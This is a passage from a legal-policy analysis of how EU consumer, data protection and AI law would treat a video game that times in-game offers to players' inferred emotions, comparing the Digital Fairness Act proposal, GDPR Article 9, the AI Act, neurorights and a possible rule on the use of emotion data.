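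They are right about someone who has just lost a job or a parent, but the new wording probably changes nothing for someone who has just lost three matches, and it may make matters worse. The Commission's 2021 guidance already treats vulnerability as dependent on the situation and doesn't set a minimum level of seriousness, so it can use a teenager's passing mood as an example. A court may ignore that guidance, but it would have to apply a threshold written into the article itself.

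Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that vulnerability online is situational. Exhaustion, loneliness or emotional distress can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and companies infer those weaknesses and adapt to them. Before the proposal appeared, the DSA Observatory (2026) had suggested addressing this by making the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" a breach of professional diligence, the standard of care in the general ban on unfair practices. That would cover all four variants, because it depends on what the studio exploits and not on how grave the player's situation is.

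Business groups had warned against this approach. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) called an open-ended concept of vulnerability a "critical conceptual misstep", arguing that the law already protects vulnerable groups. That argument works fairly well for children and people with disabilities, but less well for passing moods, because the existing rules were not written with moods in mind and no EU court has applied them to an inferred mood.

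#### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 is the best prospect for an adult in variant A. It would ban traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The ban would apply even without biometric data, a vulnerable consumer or significant harm. The DSA has a similar ban, but it applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers.

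Article 10 covers how an interface is operated as well as how it looks, and that includes choosing the minute at which a particular player sees a discount. The studio would argue that the article is only about screens, and that its shop looks the same to a calm player as to a frustrated one. The parties would still dispute whether the timing manipulates the player, much as they would under the present directive, and they would still need the studio's logs.

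An annex would prohibit ten design practices in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could extend this list by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. It might therefore be able to ban offers timed to an inferred mood without a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over this power because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators. A ban on a whole sales technique would be hard to justify as a non-essential change.

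#### Loot boxes, pay-to-win and the off switch

The rules for games are more concrete. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) quotes them from a draft that leaked the day before publication. Article 15 would provide that companies "shall not offer paid-for variable reward systems to minors", meaning loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs. Article 16 would also ban offering minors "pay-to-progress and pay-to-win mechanisms".

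A powerful weapon that the shooter offers after a run of defeats is fairly clearly pay-to-win. The studio could not sell it to a player it knows to be under 18 in any of the variants, whatever prompted the offer. If the game used its own currency, Article 14 would also require the studio to show the weapon's price in real money and to switch off paid currency for minors until a parent approves.

Adults could still buy all of these things. Games would have to show adults the loot box odds and let them switch loot boxes off. Meineck finds it strange that Article 13 protects vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices while the rules on loot boxes and pay-to-win do not mention them.

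The bans for minors might reach adults indirectly, because they also apply when a game is directed at minors. Under the leaked recitals, a PEGI rating, the age label on games in most of Europe, can be evidence of this, and minors count as a significant part of the audience once they make up 25% of it. According to Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, it is unclear how a game with both teenage and adult players should handle pay-to-progress purchases. If the shooter had a PEGI 16 rating, the studio might find it simplest to withdraw the weapon for everyone, in which case the age rating would protect frustrated adults more than any rule about emotions.

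Article 17 of the proposal would require an off switch for features that "encourage compulsive or excessive use", such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. A system that predicts when a player will quit and lowers the difficulty to prevent it, as in Sony's patent, might be such a feature, but a timed discount is not obviously one. Article 3(3) also classes continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a studio that used an anger score to stop players logging off could break consumer law without selling them anything.

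The table assumes that the shooter's offer counts as advertising and that the game is not directed at minors as a whole.

| Article | Adult, variants A and B | Adult, variants C and D | Player the studio knows is under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: interfaces | Prohibited if the timing is manipulative | Same | Same |
| 12: advertising | No effect | No targeting with the pulse, if it is health data, or with sensitive messages | No targeting by profiling |
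| 13: prices | Prohibited only for a player known to be vulnerable, if harm is likely | Same | Prohibited if harm is likely |
| 16: pay-to-win | No effect | No effect | No sale of the weapon |
| 17: compulsive use | Off switch, if the feature qualifies | Same | Same |

### Reactions and next steps

Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the list of banned designs but criticises the off switch. The Commission considered but rejected turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features. The fear is that, as with cookie banners, companies will make the controls tiresome and the public will blame the law.

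The same criticism also includes the legal worry that companies will use the switch as a defence. The shooter's publisher could put "personalised offers" in a menu and argue that an offer is not manipulative if the player could have turned it off. Legislators could settle this with one sentence stating that an off switch does not make a practice fair.

Meineck would ban tracking and profiling for advertising and allow only contextual advertisements, such as those for sports equipment in a fitness app. This might not stop the shooter from offering a discount after three defeats. The studio would call the discount contextual because it responds to the match on the screen. That description is reasonable for a fixed rule that applies to everyone who loses three times, but not for a model that compares each player with their own average.

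The games industry thinks the proposal goes much too far. In a joint statement reproduced in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation argue that the act would damage a successful European industry, leave players with fewer games and undermine protections that already work, such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports their more specific complaints that the draft defines pay-to-win so poorly that almost any purchase could qualify, and that it treats every game rated below PEGI 18 as aimed at children.

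The complaint about ratings has merit, because a rating shows who a game is suitable for, not whom the publisher had in mind. Petrov adds that PEGI has rated games with paid random items 16 or higher since June 2026. If any rating below 18 marks a game as aimed at minors, a 16 rating given because of loot boxes would trigger the ban on them. However, this is the strictest available reading, since the leaked recitals treat a rating as evidence of a game's audience but not as conclusive. Germany's industry association, called game, also objects that the same bans would apply at age 6 and at age 17.

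None of these complaints concerns the use of players' emotions, on which the proposal gives the industry little to complain about.

Parliament and the Council now have to take positions and agree on the text of the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply twelve months after it enters into force. Members of Parliament who want to restore the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can cite the Commission's own impact assessment. Parliament and the Council are unlikely to move quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and a year later Parliament still has no position on its GDPR half. At that pace, the Act would be unlikely to apply before 2029, and the current directive would remain in force until then.

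### Adding emotion to Article 9

Ienca and Malgieri, Häuselmann and Steindl all favour stronger protection for emotional or mental data, and the most direct way to provide it is to add such data to the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR. Steindl's "mind data" is the most developed version of this idea. No EU institution has proposed this change. A member state could not simply make the change alone, because Article 9(4) lets national law set further conditions only for genetic, biometric and health data.

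Recent proposals would narrow Article 9. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited it to data that directly reveals a listed fact, which would have excluded most inferences. The Commission dropped that limit from the published proposal, which still adds exceptions to Article 9 and no new categories.

The main objection is that the new category would cover every game log. One possible reply is to limit it by purpose, as Article 9 already does for biometric data, which it covers only when the controller processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. The new category could cover data that a controller processes to infer a person's emotional state. The log of defeats would then stay ordinary data while the studio used it for matchmaking, and become sensitive when the studio fed it into the frustration model. The CJEU ruled in *Meta* that a company's aims do not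 matter, but that ruling would not rule out this approach, because the purpose would be part of the definition.

The drawback of this reply is that a definition based on purpose gives companies a reason to describe their purposes differently. The studio, for example, would say it was predicting which players will quit.

The objection that adding emotion to Article 9's list would only make players tick one more consent box is weaker now that other laws use the list. The DSA's ban on advertising with special category data has no exception for consent, and Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban beyond platforms. If emotion were added to the list, emotionally targeted advertising would become unlawful under both, without any change to either. *Nevermind* could still operate with its players' explicit consent, because it uses their fear to run the game, not to advertise.

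### Removing the biometric condition from the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system that infers people's emotions or intentions is an emotion recognition system only if it works "on the basis of their biometric data". If legislators deleted those words, variants A (telemetry) and D (typed words) would fall under the same rules as variant B (webcam). The studio would have to tell players about the system straight away, and meet the high-risk duties from December 2027.

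In 2021, a joint opinion of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on using AI to infer emotions and did not mention any type of input. This is the closest thing to an official request for a rule that applies whatever data the inference is drawn from. Parliament's position of June 2023 was narrower. It would have extended the proposed AI Act's definition of emotion recognition to "thoughts" and "states of mind", and to "biometric-based data", which meant signals from the body or behaviour that need not identify anyone. The final Act achieved much of the second change by leaving identification out of its definition of biometric data. Neither version would cover emotion inferred from a list of a player's defeats.

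The obvious objection to removing the biometric condition is that the definition would become too broad, mainly because it includes "intentions". A web shop's model that predicts who is about to buy something would be an emotion recognition system, and so would nearly every recommendation engine. Because the Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace, employers would need legal advice on software that checks whether a draft email sounds angry.

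Supporters could answer by removing the condition for emotions and keeping it for intentions. They could also remove it only from Article 50, which contains the duty to inform people, and leave the high-risk list and the workplace ban unchanged. A notice is a modest remedy, but it would help players more in variant A than in variant B, where they at least know that the game uses a camera. A studio could still avoid giving notice by choosing its labels carefully, because "likelihood of quitting" is an intention, not an emotion.

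No bill would make this change, and legislators kept the same definition when they amended the Act in July 2026. The next natural opportunity comes by August 2028, when the Commission is due to review whether the high-risk areas and transparency duties need additions. But the definition can change only through new legislation.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that data protection law lets people check the information that goes into a system but gives them little control over the conclusions drawn from it. They would leave the list of sensitive data unchanged and instead require companies to justify certain inferences, whatever the subject.

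The right would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

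People could then challenge an inference that they considered unreasonable.

The shooter would do badly on this test. The studio could argue that defeats are a fairly acceptable basis for guessing that a player is frustrated, but it would have more trouble explaining why frustration is an acceptable reason to time a sale. It would also have to disclose the model's reliability, and if the model resembled the one in the earlier calculation, only 31% of its flags would be right. A company that had to publish that figure might drop the model to avoid the embarrassment.

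But the right might not apply to the shooter. A five-euro offer is less important than a decision about a loan or a job, and Wachter and Mittelstadt designed the threshold to exclude trivial inferences. The right would apply more easily if the studio sold the score to an insurer, or if it kept making offers for months to a player who could not stop.

One criticism is that much of the proposed right already exists. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!*, argue that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions about people as well as to facts. Since 2019, the CJEU has also held, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt could reply that these rights help only people who already know that a company has scored them, and leave it to those people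 to act. Under the new right, the company would have to justify its inferences first. The GDPR's impact assessment comes closest to this, but the company does not have to show it to anyone outside.

Someone would also have to decide what is reasonable. Regulators can check a percentage, but whether frustration is an acceptable ground for a sale is a moral judgement, and different authorities would give companies different answers until the courts settled it. The GDPR's fairness principle already has this problem.

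The right remains an academic proposal, and the EU has not legislated for it.

### Neural and mental data

Other proposals began with brain scanners and headsets. In *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights, including a right to mental privacy. Legislators who took up the subject have mostly protected data from the nervous system. California's privacy law has treated neural data as sensitive since 2025, but its definition excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". This category would cover data a game studio collected with a headset that reads electrical activity in the brain, but not frustration the studio inferred from a player's defeats.

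UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, has a wider scope, covering neural data and other data from which someone can infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity, advises against non-medical use on children, and asks governments to regulate products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction. The invented shooter's headset in variant C would be a reasonable candidate for such rules, but variant A is doubtful because its log of defeats does not come from neurotechnology.

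The recommendation is not binding. Member states must submit it to their national authorities and report on what they do in response, but they need not legislate, and a player could not rely on it in court.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a binding data protection treaty, Convention 108. The modernised convention's list of sensitive data, like the GDPR's, omits emotion. In its 2021 guidelines on facial recognition, the convention's committee wrote that linking affect recognition to hiring, insurance or education "should be prohibited". The uses it condemned there do not include sales to consumers. The committee later commissioned a report on neural data from Eduardo Bertoni and Ienca and began to prepare guidelines on neuroscience. Such guidelines are not binding, although they can influence how national authorities interpret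 the convention.

Christoph Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, opposes new rights of this kind. He argues that they inflate the list of human rights and treat the brain as exceptional without good reason, and that lawmakers should develop existing rights instead. His point about the brain is hard to rebut for emotion data, because the player in the shooter is no better off if the studio infers their frustration from a losing streak than from a scalp sensor.

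In *Beyond Neural Data*, Patrick Magee, Ienca and Nita Farahany (2024) in effect accept this and widen the protected category to "cognitive biometric data", which includes eye movements, heart rate and other bodily signals when a company uses them to infer mental states. This would cover variants B and C and the sound of the voice in D. It would cover variant A only if the studio used something like trigger pressure, as under the AI Act, because the category still depends on signals from the body. Ienca and Malgieri's older term, mental data, has no such limit and includes the log of defeats, so it is open to the same objection as a new category in Article 9.

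## What a rule on emotion data would need to cover

Neural data, cognitive biometric data and mental data are different answers to the question of what a rule on emotion data should apply to. The rule could apply to the signals that go into the system, the conclusion that comes out, or what the company does with that conclusion.

### Input, output or use

| Rule defined by | A: telemetry | B: webcam | C: heart rate | D: chat |
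|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (face, voice, pulse) | Missed, unless the model uses trigger pressure or similar | Caught | Caught | Voice caught, words missed |
| Output (any conclusion about a feeling) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Use (pricing, timing of offers, keeping people playing) | Offer caught | Offer caught | Offer caught | Offer caught |

An input rule is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see that a game has asked for the camera. It can also be justified in principle, since people can choose how they play but have little control over their pulse. However, players don't fully control gameplay data either, since nobody chooses to lose three matches. A studio can also escape an input rule by dropping one variable, such as trigger pressure.

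EU law already has an output rule, but it protects workers. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 7(1)(a) bars the apps' automated monitoring and decision-making systems from processing "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of these people. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), so courts have had little chance to interpret it.

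Article 7 does not mention faces or pulses. If a delivery app notices that a courier has refused three orders in a row and is braking harder than usual, and concludes that he is frustrated, that conclusion is the kind of data Article 7 names. If he then goes home and loses three matches of the shooter, no equivalent rule covers the frustration score the game gives him.

The directive shows that legislators can define what a rule covers by what a system outputs, but games are a harder case than deliveries. A delivery platform has few good reasons to know a courier's mood, whereas a game may have several for knowing a player's. A rule based on output would also miss a hand-written instruction that could replace the model, because such an instruction produces no conclusion about anybody.

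A use rule would treat the four variants alike, since the offer is the same in each. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, similarly describes the Commission's concern about personalised advertising as an objection to using information about a consumer's individual vulnerability. But a use rule covers only the uses it lists. A list written for shops and games would leave out software that scores job candidates' faces and a border control project that tried to detect lying, both of which Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga also discuss.

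A use rule also has to say what the company is using, which brings part of the output definition back in. A combined version might read:

> A trader must not use an estimate of a consumer's emotional state to set a price, to time an offer or to discourage the consumer from stopping.

This wording is only an illustration, and several of its words cause trouble.

### Wrong guesses and feelings that last seconds

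The word "estimate" means that the rule also covers wrong inferences. If it covered only correct ones, a studio could defend itself by showing that its model was inaccurate, as it could under the "reasonable certainty" threshold in the Digital Fairness Act. Still, a calm player who sees the discount by mistake has not had a weakness exploited. An authority could fine the studio for the practice as a whole, but refunds would be harder to award because few players could prove what they felt. It would be simpler to let anyone who bought through a timed offer return the item.

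A rule should apply even if the feeling is brief and nobody stores the score. Duration matters for health data, but a game can make a sale in the few seconds when a player is upset.

Deleting the score removes evidence, but that doesn't justify making studios keep every player's moods for inspection. A studio could instead keep each version of the model, its threshold and the action it triggers. An investigator could then run two invented sessions through the system, one with two defeats and one with three, and see whether the shop changes. Melhart and colleagues call this kind of outside checking "auditability" and describe its absence as a serious blind spot of the games industry.

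The rule should also apply when data is processed on the player's device. The GDPR may not cover an unconnected console, but a rule about the trader's conduct would apply whether or not the GDPR did. Lawmakers could still reasonably set lighter storage and security duties for studios that keep data on the device.

### Scores that never name a feeling

The AEPD guide mentions models that "predict churn/emotion from time-series". The same model can produce either label from the same data. The guide also warns of profiles that mark players as "susceptible to spend". Meineck gives examples from advertising, where companies sort people into groups such as those who shop like mad and those who think of themselves as losers.

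A studio could also time its offers without inferring feelings. Suppose it shows the discount 10,000 times after three straight defeats and 10,000 times at other moments, and sells 400 weapons in the first case and 200 in the second. A model trained on those sales will learn that three defeats double the chance of a purchase. Its output is "likely to buy", and although nobody has labelled anything as frustration, the weapon appears at the same moment as before.

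Adding "or a prediction of the consumer's behaviour" to the rule would close this gap, but it would also ban most personalised marketing, such as a shop recommending boots to someone who has just bought skis. A narrower test would be whether the same player, with the same purchase history, would have seen the offer an hour earlier. If so, the offer rests on settled preferences. If only the losing streak made the difference, the studio would have to give a reason for the offer other than the player's state of mind.

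The test is imperfect. A shop that offers ammunition to someone who has just run out would also need a reason, and it has an obvious one. But the shooter's publisher would say it has an equally obvious reason to offer a better weapon to someone who is losing. Lawyers would probably argue about this test more than any other part of the rule.

It is easier to deal with a studio that relabels a score to avoid the rule. Sibony and colleagues list an Article 29 in the Digital Fairness Act that would ban conduct undermining compliance with the act's digital chapter. But that chapter would first need to include a rule on emotion.

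### Consent and children

Consent should be enough to allow uses that players want, as in *Nevermind*, but not the timed offer, because players consent while calm and then pay while upset. The Platform Work Directive's rule for couriers has no exception for people who consent, and neither do the DSA's bans on targeted advertising.

The case for a ban is arguably weaker for players than for couriers, because a courier depends on the app for income while a player can buy another game, and adults may accept whatever discounts they like. But players would lose very little under a ban, because the studio could still give everybody the same discount.

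A ban without a consent exception also helps children, because the studio does not need to know which players are children. The Digital Fairness Act's rules on advertising and prices depend on what the trader knows about a person's age, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the act leaves age checks to a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act. Such rules would not protect the boy on his sister's account. Children would need extra protection only where the rule lets adults consent, as with a horror game that reads faces. In that case, the camera could stay off until a parent turns it on.

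### Seeing the score, and who answers for it

Melhart and colleagues describe "open player models", an idea borrowed from educational software, in which a separate module shows players what the system has predicted about them. Because the module sits outside the main pipeline, it should in principle take little work to add. The shooter's pause menu could show that the game currently rates the player as frustrated, with a button to reject the rating. Pressing the button should immediately stop the studio from using the rating, without any argument about whether it is accurate.

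They also note that some systems work less well when people can see how they work. That is a fair point about horror games, where showing a fear score during play would spoil the effect and a summary after the session would be enough. But it is a bad argument for hiding why the in-game shop offered a discount. If the discount stops selling once players know why it appeared, that is decent evidence that the timing was manipulative.

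Responsibility is hard to assign. In variant C, one company may make the headset that measures the pulse, an analytics supplier may turn it into a score, the publisher may attach the discount, and a console maker may run the shop and take a share of the sale. Melhart and colleagues warn that there is often no clear chain of responsibility linking the original data, the models built on it and third-party AI.

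The publisher should answer to the player, because it connected the score to the sale. But a publisher that buys a score called "conversion window" may not know what is in it, so the supplier should also have a duty to state what the score predicts and from which signals. The AI Act already divides duties between providers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. Console makers control licensing and access to their platforms, as the AEPD guide points out, so they could refuse games that break the rule. But that would put a lot of trust in companies that earn money from the same sales.

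### Games with good reasons to infer feelings

The ban that Europe's data protection authorities called for in 2021 would make the AI Director in *Left 4 Dead* unlawful, while the illustrative rule would allow it. It is less clear how the rule would treat Sony's patented system, because an easier level can discourage a player from stopping. Some players would welcome the help, but it could keep others playing late into the night. A narrower rule could apply only once a player has tried to leave or has passed a time limit they set themselves.

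A studio can also use difficulty to drive sales, as the dismissed lawsuit against Electronic Arts alleged. The words "to time an offer" would need to cover a studio that makes a level harder for a frustrated player to sell a way past it, because the studio is creating the moment for its offer.

A ban on making people feel worse would be a mistake, because some games raise stress on purpose. *Nevermind* does so for entertainment and *StartleMart* for treatment. Melhart and colleagues quote guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE that intelligent systems should not cause harm "by either amplifying or dampening human emotional experience", and the reference to harm is essential. Accessibility features often lower stress, for example by clearing the screen when a player seems overwhelmed, and they too would fit poorly within the 2021 exceptions for health and research.

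Distress detection is the best reason not to ban inference outright. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga cite the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who took her own life after an online service's algorithm had shown her content about self-harm and suicide. To recognise that a user is in danger and stop such recommendations, a service would have to infer something about the user's state of mind. A rule on use would allow this but bar the service from passing the result to its advertising or sales systems.

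The 2021 ban needs an exception for research and a definition of what counts as research. Truth on the Market reports that the governments' May 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus requires research to be autonomous and independent, with verifiable and transparent results. *Rekindle*, the university project, would probably qualify, but a publisher's playtest laboratory that keeps its findings secret probably would not, even if it studies frustration only to fix a badly designed level. A rule that prohibits particular uses of emotion data does not need to define research.

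### Is everything emotion data?

Critics of EU data law would see most of these ideas as further overreach. Truth on the Market, which complains about a "law of everything", argues that the governments' changes to the Omnibus would give the EDPB still more influence, including over the criteria for profiling decisions. The words "emotional state" would draw the "law of everything" complaint too, because people show some feeling in nearly everything they do, such as how fast they type, which song they skip or when they stop playing.

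This objection largely succeeds against an output rule inside the GDPR, even if the rule covers only data that a company processes to infer a feeling. It is much weaker against a use rule, under which the studio could still log matches, balance weapons and study its players, subject to the GDPR's ordinary rules. The studio would have to think about emotion only when setting a price, making an offer or trying to stop somebody from leaving. A use rule would not affect a trailer with sad music, which plays on feelings without estimating what any particular viewer feels.

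The reply works less well if the rule's central word is "vulnerability". EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* argues that digital services make all their users vulnerable by exposing them to harm by design. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asks lawmakers to redefine the "average consumer" to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. Both positions have considerable merit. But if everyone is always vulnerable, a ban on exploiting vulnerability prohibits most advertising, and courts unwilling to go that far might interpret it so narrowly that it prohibits very little. A rule on estimates of one person's feelings at one moment would cover less, and the studio knows whether it has made such an estimate, except where a proxy is involved.

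A rule that restricts only particular uses of emotion data would not stop a company from collecting a history of people's moods for a purpose legislators have not foreseen. The main obstacle would be the GDPR's purpose limitation, and how much that restricts a company usually depends on what the company writes in its notice.

The table applies these choices to five proposals, and "disputed" marks the entries on which lawyers would probably disagree. The Article 9 column is for the version limited to data processed to infer a feeling. The AI Act column is for an amendment that deletes the biometric condition but keeps the word "intentions". The DSA Observatory's suggested duty not to exploit "digital vulnerability" would have much the same entries as the Digital Fairness Act, except that it would more clearly cover variant A.

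| Choice | Emotion added to Article 9 | AI Act without the biometric condition | 2021 call for a ban | Right to reasonable inferences | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers variant A? | Yes: any signal counts | Disputed: a simple formula may not be AI | Yes: names no type of input | Disputed: a five-euro offer may be too trivial | Disputed: timing must count as manipulation |
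| Covers wrong guesses? | Yes: accuracy is irrelevant under *Meta* | Yes: the system's purpose decides | Yes: bans the attempt | Yes: the company must show reliability | Partly: the pricing rule needs "reasonable certainty" |
| Covers a score deleted on the device? | Disputed: the publisher may not be a controller | Yes: regulates the product | Yes: bans the system | Disputed: same problem as Article 9 | Yes: regulates the trader's conduct |
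| Covers "likely to quit"? | Disputed: may count as behaviour, not feeling | Yes: it is an intention | Disputed: mentions only emotions | Yes: labels do not matter | Disputed: only if the offer manipulates |
| Does consent make the offer lawful? | Often: explicit consent lifts the ban, but not the advertising bans | Not needed: a notice is enough | No: has no such exception | Disputed: the test is justification | Disputed: an off switch may become a defence |
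| Extra protection for children? | Some: parents authorise consent | Little: the notice must reach them | None needed: everyone gets the ban | None of its own | Strong: no pay-to-win sales to known minors |
| Can players see and contest the score? | Partly: only if the studio keeps it | No: the notice gives no score | No: assumes there is none | Yes: this is its main aim | No: covers practices, not records |
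| Who answers? | Each controller; disputed for suppliers that hold only codes | Provider and deployer, with separate duties | Not stated | The company that draws the inference | The trader; disputed for the console maker's shop |
| Spares helpful uses? | Partly: even an easier level needs explicit consent | Yes, but with high-risk paperwork | Only health and research | Mostly: a hint is easy to justify | Mostly: some features need an off switch |
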